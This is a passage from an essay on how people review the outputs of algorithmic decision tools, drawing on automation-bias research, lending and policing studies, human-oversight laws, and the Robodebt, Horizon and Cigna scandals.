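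The obvious objection is that deferring to a more accurate tool is rational. Suppose an officer gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the tool gets 5% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the tool will be right about two times in three, so an officer who always deferred to it would make fewer mistakes than one who never did.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply with their own case. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The scoring tool rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the tool's data include too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a good reason to doubt the tool's rating for this particular applicant.

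That seems right, but it answers only part of the objection, because many officers have no such reason. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, for instance when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check. The pathologists' results also show how hard it is to judge deference at the time. They adopted the AI's contrary estimate 67 times, and doing so improved their accuracy in 29 of those cases. The fault in strong bias is therefore better described as deferring without asking whether the tool tends to get such cases wrong. A reviewer who asks that question and then defers has exercised judgment, even if the answer is wrong.

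Some professionals defer to tools they hardly trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. This is closer to a half-noticed lapse, and showing these judges how inaccurate a tool is would not change much, since they already suspect it.

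### How a tool's mistake differs from a person's

Poor checking matters more with tools than with people because a tool repeats the same mistake across cases. Ten loan officers working alone will make different mistakes. One distrusts restaurants, another is tired on Fridays, and a third misreads pension documents, so an applicant whom one wrongly refuses may do better with the next. A tool with no field for severance pay makes the same mistake about every applicant who has taken severance, at every branch, until someone changes it. If several banks rely on the same credit bureau score, an applicant may meet the same mistake at all of them.

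Reviewers may also be looking for mistakes in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of general-purpose AI systems "jagged" because leading systems can do some difficult tasks well but fail at simpler ones. A reviewer who has seen a tool handle hard files may stop worrying about the easy ones, which is reasonable but mistaken.

Most importantly, the reviewer's errors become correlated with the tool's. A second check is useful because the second person is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. Skitka's students without the monitor missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed about 41%. The events were identical, so the difference came from having a monitor that failed to announce them. In a further experiment with 144 students, two-person crews did no better than people working alone, though the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to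 solve. Both members of a crew saw the same announcements, so the second person was not an independent check.

The students with the monitor still did better overall in the first experiment, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained more on the events the monitor announced than they lost on the ones it missed.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how such a trade can affect people. Suppose unaided professionals decide 10,000 loan applications and get 1,000 wrong, while a tool gets 500 of the same applications wrong. Reviewers who see the tool's recommendations fix 30% of its mistakes, which leaves 350, but wrongly overrule 1% of its 9,500 right answers, which adds 95. The total is 445 errors, less than half the number the professionals made alone.

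The remaining 350 errors show the correlation. Professionals would have got about 50 of the tool's 500 problem files wrong if they had decided them without seeing its recommendations and had found them no harder than other files.

Let *c* be the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers correct. The total number of errors is then 500 × (1 − *c*) + 95. Even if reviewers correct nothing, the total is 595, so poor correction alone never makes this tool worse than unaided professionals. But the tool would make only 500 errors if it decided alone, so reviewers who correct less than 19% of its mistakes add more errors than they remove. The tool would increase total errors only if it were much less accurate. It would have to make more than about 910 mistakes if reviewers corrected none of them, or more than about 1,300 if they corrected 30%.

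The result changes if the tool's mistakes share a cause. Suppose that 1,000 of the applicants have irregular incomes, that unaided professionals misjudge 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else, and that all 500 of the tool's mistakes are in this group.

| Tool's mistakes that reviewers correct | Errors among 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes | Errors among the other 9,000 | All errors |
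|---|---|---|---|
| No tool in use | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 505 | 90 | 595 |
| 19% | 410 | 90 | 500 |
| 30% | 355 | 90 | 445 |
| 81% | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 100% | 5 | 90 | 95 |

If all 500 of the tool's mistakes fall on applicants with irregular incomes and reviewers correct the original 30% of them, the error rate for this group rises from 10% to 35.5%, while for everyone else it falls from 10% to 1%. The tool harms the group unless reviewers correct at least 81% of the mistakes. At a 30% correction rate, the group is worse off even if it receives only some of the mistakes, provided it receives more than about 130.

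A bank that tracks only its total error rate would call this tool a success. Whether it is one depends on whether 810 fewer errors among most applicants can justify 255 more among the rest, which can't be judged from the total. Defenders of tools can fairly point out that a single cause is easier to find and fix than a thousand unrelated slips, but reviewers who have stopped checking are unlikely to look for it.

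### Losing the skill to check

Correction rates may also fall over time. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that lack of practice can erode ordinary job skills, such as reading a scan or a set of accounts, much as "ethical deskilling" is supposed to erode moral judgment. They add that professionals who seldom decide alone may lose confidence in their ability to do so, which would make strong bias more likely. They offer no measurements for either claim.

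Some evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced it to help spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors worked without the tool rather than how well they caught its mistakes, although both depend on knowing what to look for.

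In the invented example, suppose that loss of skill cuts the correction rate from 30% to 10%. Total errors rise from 445 to 545, and errors among applicants with irregular incomes rise from 355 to 455. The reviewers now do more harm than good, but the total is still far below the original 1,000, so a manager who compares the two may see no reason to worry. The old figure is also out of date, because professionals who have lost practice might now make more than 1,000 errors without the tool.

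## The view that tools reduce human lapses or bring them to light

The professionals in that invented example made 1,000 errors before they had any software. Their bank would probably never have found most of them, because each was in a separate file and had its own cause. Defenders of decision tools point to errors like these. They accept that tools make mistakes and that some discriminate, but they think unaided judgment is the larger ethical problem, because it often treats people unfairly and leaves hardly any evidence of why.

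### What goes wrong without a tool

If one bank officer would approve a loan application and another would decline it, the applicant's result depends on which officer reviews it, even though either decision might be defensible. Officers who believe in treating like cases alike can fail to do so for years without noticing, because each sees only their own decisions. A lender can measure the problem if it assigns applications at random, as the Chinese small-business lender does. Over enough files, every officer gets a similar mix of applicants, so a large gap between two officers' approval rates must come from the officers.

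A fixed model gives identical answers to identical files. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) lists consistency among the benefits of delegating decisions to software. A consistent tool can still be unfair, for example if it turns down everyone on parental leave.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give an example of the harm poor judgment can do. Judges in New York decide whether to jail defendants before trial by predicting whether they will fail to appear in court. Compared with a model that used age, current charge and criminal record, the judges jailed many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones, partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge. In a simulation, following the model would have cut the jail population by 42% without increasing missed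 court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants, who account for nearly 90% of jail stays, would have benefited most. The 42% figure is an estimate, because nobody knows whether the people judges jailed would have come to court, and it assumes that judges would follow the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main argument, however, is about proof. American law forbids treating people worse because of their race or sex, but a rejected applicant who sues has to prove why someone made the decision. People lie about their reasons, and honest people often don't know them. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The experimenters asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the participants persistently said no. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite research on implicit bias, which is much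 more disputed, but their argument requires only that people are unreliable when they report their own reasons.

### Rerunning a decision with one fact changed

Machine-learning models are opaque too, in that nobody can tell what one will decide by reading its code. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that an investigator can instead question the choices people made about which outcome the model predicts, what information it can use and which past cases it learned from. The investigator can also run the finished model as often as necessary, on real or invented applicants.

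A hypothetical lending model uses sex as an input. It puts a woman's chance of default at 8.4%, and the bank declines her because it rejects anyone above 8%. An investigator changes "female" to "male" in her file, leaves every other entry alone and runs the model again. If the estimate falls to 7.1%, a man with the same file would have got the loan. The investigator can repeat this for all 10,000 applications and count how many decisions change, and in whose favour.

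The same test is hard to run on a loan officer. If asked whether a man would have got the loan, the officer may say no and believe it, but the answer could still be wrong. Handing back the file with a man's name on it achieves little, because the officer remembers the first version. Past decisions may not help much either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, hardly any two candidates will be similar enough to compare.

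Researchers get around this by testing many people at once. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but it can't show that a particular employer rejected an applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a death sentence for a similar reason, requiring proof of discrimination in the particular case.

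*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that researchers at Lehigh University gave commercial language models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race. The models consistently recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The tools were not neutral, but the researchers could show this by testing them, without a confession or a lawsuit.

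Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies only partly to language models. A credit model has a specific aim, such as predicting default, and an investigator can ask whether that aim was reasonable. A bank that asks a general-purpose language model for a lending recommendation has no such aim to show the investigator, who can only test the outputs.

### Models that never see the applicant's sex

The one-change test can miss discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, point out that lenders rarely give their models protected traits such as race. Changing a trait that the model doesn't receive has no effect on its decision, so the model passes. It may still treat women worse if it penalises career breaks or part-time work, which are correlated with sex. The investigator could change those entries as well, but would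 then have to decide what career a male version of the applicant would have had.

Jung and colleagues instead compare people who pose the same risk. They first use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then check whether people in different groups with the same estimated risk get different decisions. Finally, they calculate how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the result.

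Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. A standard analysis, which adjusts for everything on the officers' forms, reduces the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But some of those entries, such as "furtive movements", are related to race and do little to predict whether someone has a weapon, so adjusting for them hides part of the gap. Among people equally likely to be armed, the gap was about 15 points. Frisks found a weapon only 1.7% of the time, and the gap stayed large even when the researchers allowed their risk estimates to be off by half that rate on average.

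The police made those decisions without a model, but their conduct could be analyzed because they had to fill in a standard form after every stop. This weakens the claim that only algorithms can be examined in this way. Tools do have a practical advantage, because they can produce such records as a by-product.

Deleting the sensitive variable can also make matters worse. Suppose managers rate men accurately but give every woman the lowest score. A model without data on sex has to weight the ratings the same way for everyone, while a model with that data can give them no weight for women. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated college admissions with data on American students. They held the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the class if the model ignored race and 19% if it used race. American courts might well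 forbid a model that uses race.

The one-change test also misses differences in accuracy. A lender may apply a credit score in the same way to everyone, even though the score reflects some people's finances less accurately than others'. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that equally precise credit scores would remove about half of the disparity in US mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. Stand-in variables and uneven accuracy therefore limit the third view but do not refute it. Passing the one-change test proves little about a model that does not use sex or race as an input, but investigators have other ways to find the unfairness.

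### What override logs show about reviewers

When a professional makes the final decision, the software can store the recommendation, the decision, the reviewer's name and the time. Kleinberg and colleagues note that investigators can then see exactly where people departed from the algorithm. If, over several hundred files, an officer overrode the red light for 12% of men and 4% of women with the same scores, the difference would need an explanation. Investigators would also need an explanation if an officer never overrode anything and closed each file in twenty seconds.

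Chen and colleagues used records like these to link weaker decisions at the Chinese lender to approval targets, home-town ties and fatigue. Probably few of the officers could have reported these patterns in their own decisions.

Logs can also provide evidence in a reviewer's favour. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied confidential American mortgage data that include recommendations from government underwriting systems, which do not use race. Bhutta and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft that lenders often set tougher standards than these systems, so denying a loan that the system would approve is not suspicious in itself. Applicants' recorded finances explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The systems' recommendations revealed risk factors missing from the researchers' data, and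 these accounted for at least some of the remainder. The paper's 2024 version concludes that unequal treatment by lenders has recently mattered less than earlier research suggested. This finding is mostly about lenders, and a system that ignores race can still serve minority applicants badly if credit scores are less precise for them.

A log's main weakness is that it records an override but not the reason for it. An officer who approves the couple with the severance agreement and one who does a favour for a friend leave the same entry. Adding a box for reasons helps only a little, because people who don't know why they decided something will write down whatever sounds sensible. A log also can't distinguish an officer who noticed nothing from one who felt uneasy and carried on. A manager can use it to choose which files to reopen, but treating it as proof of misconduct would repeat the mistake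 of treating a high-risk flag as proof of fraud.

One proposal from behavioural ethics partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. In *Big Data & Bounded Ethicality*, Feldman and Kaplan (2018) want regulators to use data to find situations that lead to lapses, rather than individuals who are likely to commit them. They argue that unintended misconduct depends mainly on circumstances, and that profiling individuals invades privacy and perpetuates discrimination. In risky situations, the regulator would prompt people to think about the ethics of a decision while they are making it. The prompt should address the particular bias at work and appear only in those situations, since people stop noticing constant reminders.

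Feldman and Kaplan were writing about law enforcement, but an employer could do something similar with an override log. If careless approvals cluster before national holidays, the bank could prompt officers then or give them fewer files. If the problem is a shared home town, it could send the file to another officer. Finding these situations seems feasible, given the Chinese results. Whether prompts would help is more doubtful, given the problems with the research on signing at the top of a form.

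### Audits of tools, and tools as enforcers

Ethics-based auditing turns these separate tests into a routine. Mökander and colleagues define it as a structured process that assesses whether past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The subject can be a person, a department or a piece of software. They distinguish three types of audit. Functionality audits examine the rationale behind decisions, code audits review the program itself, and impact audits examine how severe and how common the program's effects are.

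The severance case shows why a bank might need more than one kind of audit. A code audit would find nothing wrong, because the software does what its designers specified. An impact audit might show that people close to retirement are refused unusually often, and a functionality audit could trace this to the missing field. Mökander and colleagues report that most serious errors in automated systems come from such flaws in the requirements, not from faulty code.

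An audit also depends on the principles chosen for it. A bank that promises only to treat identical forms identically would pass while still refusing the couple. Mökander and colleagues accept that audits don't guarantee good outcomes or determine what managers should do about the findings.

Some organisations use AI to enforce ethical rules on their own staff and suppliers, and consumers seem to like the idea. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments about companies that had put either an AI or a person in charge of upholding ethical standards. In the experiment about a bank, participants rated the arrangement 5.24 out of 7 with an AI in charge and 4.21 with a person. They also suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), which statistically explained part of the difference in ratings.

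In a further experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the person had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. They expected this to remove the AI's advantage. Willingness to buy fell sharply in both cases but stayed slightly higher for the AI, by about the same margin as before, so suspicion of motives may not fully explain the AI's advantage.

In the last experiment, participants compared an AI with a human called Everett on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the AI would produce the more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. Participants were more open to AI as an enforcer than as a moral judge, but even as an enforcer it scored slightly below the midpoint.

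These experiments measure what consumers believe, and none tested whether an AI enforcer catches more violations. The belief is also only partly right, because software has no financial stake in the outcome but the company that sets its thresholds does. Customers who trust the software to be impartial have less reason to ask who set those thresholds.

### When nobody can look, or nobody does

This whole argument depends on access to the training data and the model. Kleinberg and colleagues say that firms must store both and open them to examination, and that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In a later paper, *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues concede that the way people currently apply algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination.

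Vendors have a commercial reason to refuse to reveal how their models work, since those workings are what they sell. Public agencies are especially exposed to such refusals because many can't build these systems themselves. Even a cooperative lender may struggle to show an investigator the right model. *Financial regulation in the age of the platform economy* explains that regulators have traditionally asked lenders which variables they use and how much weight each one gets. If a model keeps learning from new data, those weights change, and a refused applicant needs the version that was running on the day of the refusal.

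If outsiders are permanently refused access to a tool, the claim that it brings lapses to light fails, except for what they can learn by comparing outcomes. A rejected applicant may then be worse off than with a loan officer, who can at least be questioned in court. Legislators can fix this by requiring records and access, so the objection applies more to unregulated tools than to tools in general.

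The claim that tools reduce lapses could be wrong even with full access. To refute it, critics would have to show that professionals treat people worse with the tool than similar professionals do without it. This requires comparing the two groups directly, including how often each ignores good advice or follows bad advice. Evidence that a tool is biased would not be enough, since defenders of the claim already accept that some tools are.

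The evidence may also exist without anyone examining it. Complaints are one reason organisations examine their decisions, and decisions made with tools may draw fewer of them. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* describes research in which sexist recruitment decisions made people less angry when they came from an algorithm than when they came from a human resources expert. Some organisations have left serious faults in their systems unexamined for years. A bank can store every recommendation and override and still learn nothing about its officers if nobody is assigned to read the log.

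## The view that the fault lies in how organisations set up review

Managers decide whether anyone reads the log, how many files an officer gets, whether the application form has a field for severance pay, and what happens to an officer who overrides the tool more often than colleagues do. People who hold the fourth view think that these decisions explain most bad reviews, and that looking for the cause in the officer's mind puts too little blame on managers. Even an officer with no biases would miss something important in some files if there were forty to clear in an afternoon.

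### Why checking a machine can be harder than doing the job

The argument began with industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks the engineers could not automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

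Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Employers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the system calls for more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, and the operators have had little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. An employer who bought the system to save on staff is unlikely to budget for this training.

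The irony that matters most for professional review is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are good. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the person's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why that judgment should be good enough to approve it.

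Checking a computer's decisions is impossible only if the reviewer and the computer work from the same information. No loan officer can recalculate a score based on 20,000 variables, but an officer can read a severance agreement that wasn't included in the score. Some of the plants Bainbridge discussed could also fail within seconds, whereas a loan application can usually wait a few days. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to asking reviewers to check the tool's calculations, but a much weaker one to asking them what the tool left out. Reviewers can answer that second question only if their employer gives them the file and enough time to read it.

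### Rules that require a human reviewer

Lawmakers have often responded to worries about decision tools by requiring a person to take part in the decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings of this kind. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

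Green argues that people cannot do what these rules expect of them. Much of his evidence comes from research on automation bias, but he also cites London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were correct. Explaining a tool's recommendations does not reliably help, since explanations can make people trust incorrect recommendations more.

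Green's more original claim is that the rules do harm, because they make a poor tool look safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court doubted the program's accuracy but allowed it as long as judges used their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it has to be accurate, which the court had doubted.

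An agency can exploit the same ambiguity. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. But when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green thinks that if officials distrust a tool enough to want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that a tool is suitable and that any human review of it works, and to get public approval before using it.

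Green's conclusion about what people can do seems too sweeping. His own evidence includes a child-welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the tool's errors. The lending studies by Chen and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues also found that human discretion improved results on average. His advice to fix any tool that leaves out something important fails in the severance case, because no existing rating system could account for it. But his complaint about the rules does not depend on people being bad at review. The policymakers in his survey made human review the main protection but rarely cited any evidence that it works.

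### Who takes the blame

When a review fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although his department had chosen the system and he had put its error rate at 96%.

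Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and so protects the system.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running.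 Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they got far more of the blame than their control over events justified.

Elish relies on her reading of press coverage and official reports, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives her some support. Members of the public judged fictional crashes involving cars that share control with a driver, and they blamed the driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

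### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a bank really wants its officer to catch the tool's mistake about the severance agreement. The officer needs time to read the file, and the file needs to contain the agreement. Without enough time, the officer can only accept the recommendation, and even an hour's careful reading would lead to the same result if the agreement were missing.

The officer must be competent to work out what the agreement is worth, since otherwise the safest course is to follow the screen. The officer also needs the authority to make an override take effect. If a supervisor reverses every override, officers will soon stop making them. The officer must also be able to object safely. Someone who loses part of a bonus with each override, or who saw a colleague lose a job after complaining, may have everything else a reviewer needs and still have good reason to keep quiet.

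More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. Doubling the time for each file does not help an officer who cannot see the agreement, and six seconds is too short to read even a complete file. In either case the officer's name goes on the decision, and the record looks as if someone had checked it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, similarly argues that when people supervise AI agents that write software, someone who understands nothing about the work can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. Lumbroso adds that a one-word approval can also follow real thought, so a short sign-off does not prove that nobody looked.

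Three scandals show what happens when these conditions are missing. They are well documented because the failures were so serious, which means they can show how an organisation undermines review but not how often this happens.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission into the scheme. According to the overview, the Department of Human Services had compared people's declared income with tax records for years before Robodebt, and its compliance officers had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to detail what it had paid and when.

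Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little work for staff as possible. The software prompted each person to explain the discrepancy online. If the person did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

An invented case shows why this was wrong. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer's tax record gives the total but not the dates. The software averages the total over 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she reported nothing, and bills her to repay benefits she was entitled to. Australian law based benefits on people's actual income in each fortnight, so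 that they would get help when they were earning little.

Under this design, the person who received the letter became the reviewer. Many of these people could not check anything. The debts could go back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers online too. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people got in touch, so the department could expect averaging to settle most cases by default.

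Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. *Beware of AI's Amorality before Making Ethical Decisions* (Keppler, 2025), which wrongly calls the system AI, reports a court finding that the government wrongly recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 people.

Officials warned of problems before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the other department involved, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists some of the warnings that followed. While the scheme was still a proposal, an official named Kimber wrote in a draft email that neither current policy nor legislation supported it, but editing softened the wording. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began writing to her supervisor and a help desk about the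 debts that averaging would create.

In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, assured staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income. Taylor wrote back that she was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. By then the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the department kept it going until November 2019.

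Officials first blamed welfare recipients, assuming that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report income and adding a 10% penalty. After the royal commission, the blame moved up the hierarchy, the reverse of the pattern Elish describes. The public service commissioner investigated 16 public servants, according to The New Daily (2024). He found 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon, who took over in 2017.

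The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and Keppler puts the settlement that followed at A$1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after evidence from the royal commission led claimants to challenge the first settlement. Earlier that year the National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its refusal to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it.

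### Horizon

The UK's Horizon scandal is a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone. Horizon is an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that Post Office branches began using in 1999. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it.

Subpostmasters had to sign off the branch accounts, so they were supposed to check the figures. Unlike the students who trusted Skitka's simulator, many of them were sure the computer was wrong. They had a strong motive to find the mistake but lacked the information to find it. In the group action *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found in 2019 that Horizon offered no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. He also found that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch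 accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Some subpostmasters signed accounts they did not believe so that they could keep trading, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases that the Post Office brought itself. The courts were meant to be a further check, but English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

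Alan Bates, the best-known person to raise the alarm, lost his branch in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's shortfalls. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of investigators appointed by the Post Office, reported faults in the system. That summer a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still spent years defending Horizon, including against Bates and 554 other claimants.

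The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his report in July 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

### Cigna

At Cigna, an American health insurer, the reviewers were doctors with the training and formal authority to overrule the software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation based on internal records and interviews, describes a system called PxDx that compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. Many states require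 a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that fifty took ten seconds. Nicholas van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, contested a refusal to pay for a blood test. Cigna said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and cannot deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment.

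The company has faced most of the criticism, not the doctors who signed. Patients in California filed a proposed class action in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed parts of it to go ahead without deciding whether the patients' account of the reviews was true.

The Cigna case supports this view because better training or a clearer screen could hardly have helped a doctor who never opened the file. Horizon supports it because the reviewers' psychology had little to do with what went wrong. Excessive trust may explain why some investigators and courts believed the software, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the subpostmasters, who told them the software was wrong.

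### What people missed and what they knew

Calling these cases system failures can blur the difference between people who did not see a problem and people who saw it and carried on. Some of what happened in Robodebt was probably unintended. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered what grounds the department had for its 10% penalty. The scheme's designers also seem to have given little thought to how a sudden demand for thousands of dollars would affect vulnerable people, though the commission left open whether this was obliviousness or "callous disregard". Officials called the penalty a "recovery fee" and the averaging "smoothing", euphemisms of the kind that Tenbrunsel and Messick list as a cause of ethical fading.

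People involved in the scheme knew about its main legal problem. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation. Eleven days later, a draft Cabinet proposal said that it would not. The draft did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed enough to remove the need for legislation, and wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. Reminding people to think about ethics does little if they are already hiding the problem.

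Other conduct is harder to classify. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance at the Department of Human Services, learned by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than planned, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) describes how, a year later, the Department of Social Services' legal team sought advice to justify averaging when its lawfulness was already in question. People who ask for a justification of a practice, rather than whether it is lawful, may well suspect that it is not. The commissioner's finding that Campbell "knew, or ought to have known" that debts could be inaccurate covers both knowledge and ignorance. Either is enough for a breach of duty, but they call for different remedies.

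The Cigna doctors presumably knew they had not read the files. If they also believed that routine refusals did not need reading, they at most half noticed their lapse. Individual Post Office investigators may have sincerely trusted Horizon in the early years, but that is much harder to say of the organisation after it received Clarke's written advice in July 2013.

### Organisations act through individuals

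A critic of the fourth view can reply that organisations act only through particular people. Someone decided to leave the phone number off the Robodebt letters, and someone wrote a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. A doctor with fifty claims on the screen can still open one of them. If everyone blames the way the work was organised, the people who organised it avoid responsibility for their decisions.

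Proponents can accept much of this, because they complain partly that researchers study the wrong people. Experiments on automation bias test the person at the screen, not the manager who decides how long that person has for each review. Managers have their own targets and are further from the applicant, which should make it easier for them to overlook the harm. Psychology may explain much more about why someone would design a 1.2-second review than about what the reviewer misses.

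The reply also creates a problem for Green, who wants institutions to approve a tool before anyone uses it. Robodebt had Cabinet approval, but officials obtained it with a proposal that left out the most important fact. The royal commission found that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office, the office that coordinates government legal services and the appeals tribunal had all failed to hinder the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members ruled against averaging in many individual cases. The department kept using it anyway. Green's proposal is stricter than anything Robodebt went through. The department would have had to publish its reasons, and outside lawyers might then have noticed the averaging, but only if officials had described the scheme honestly.

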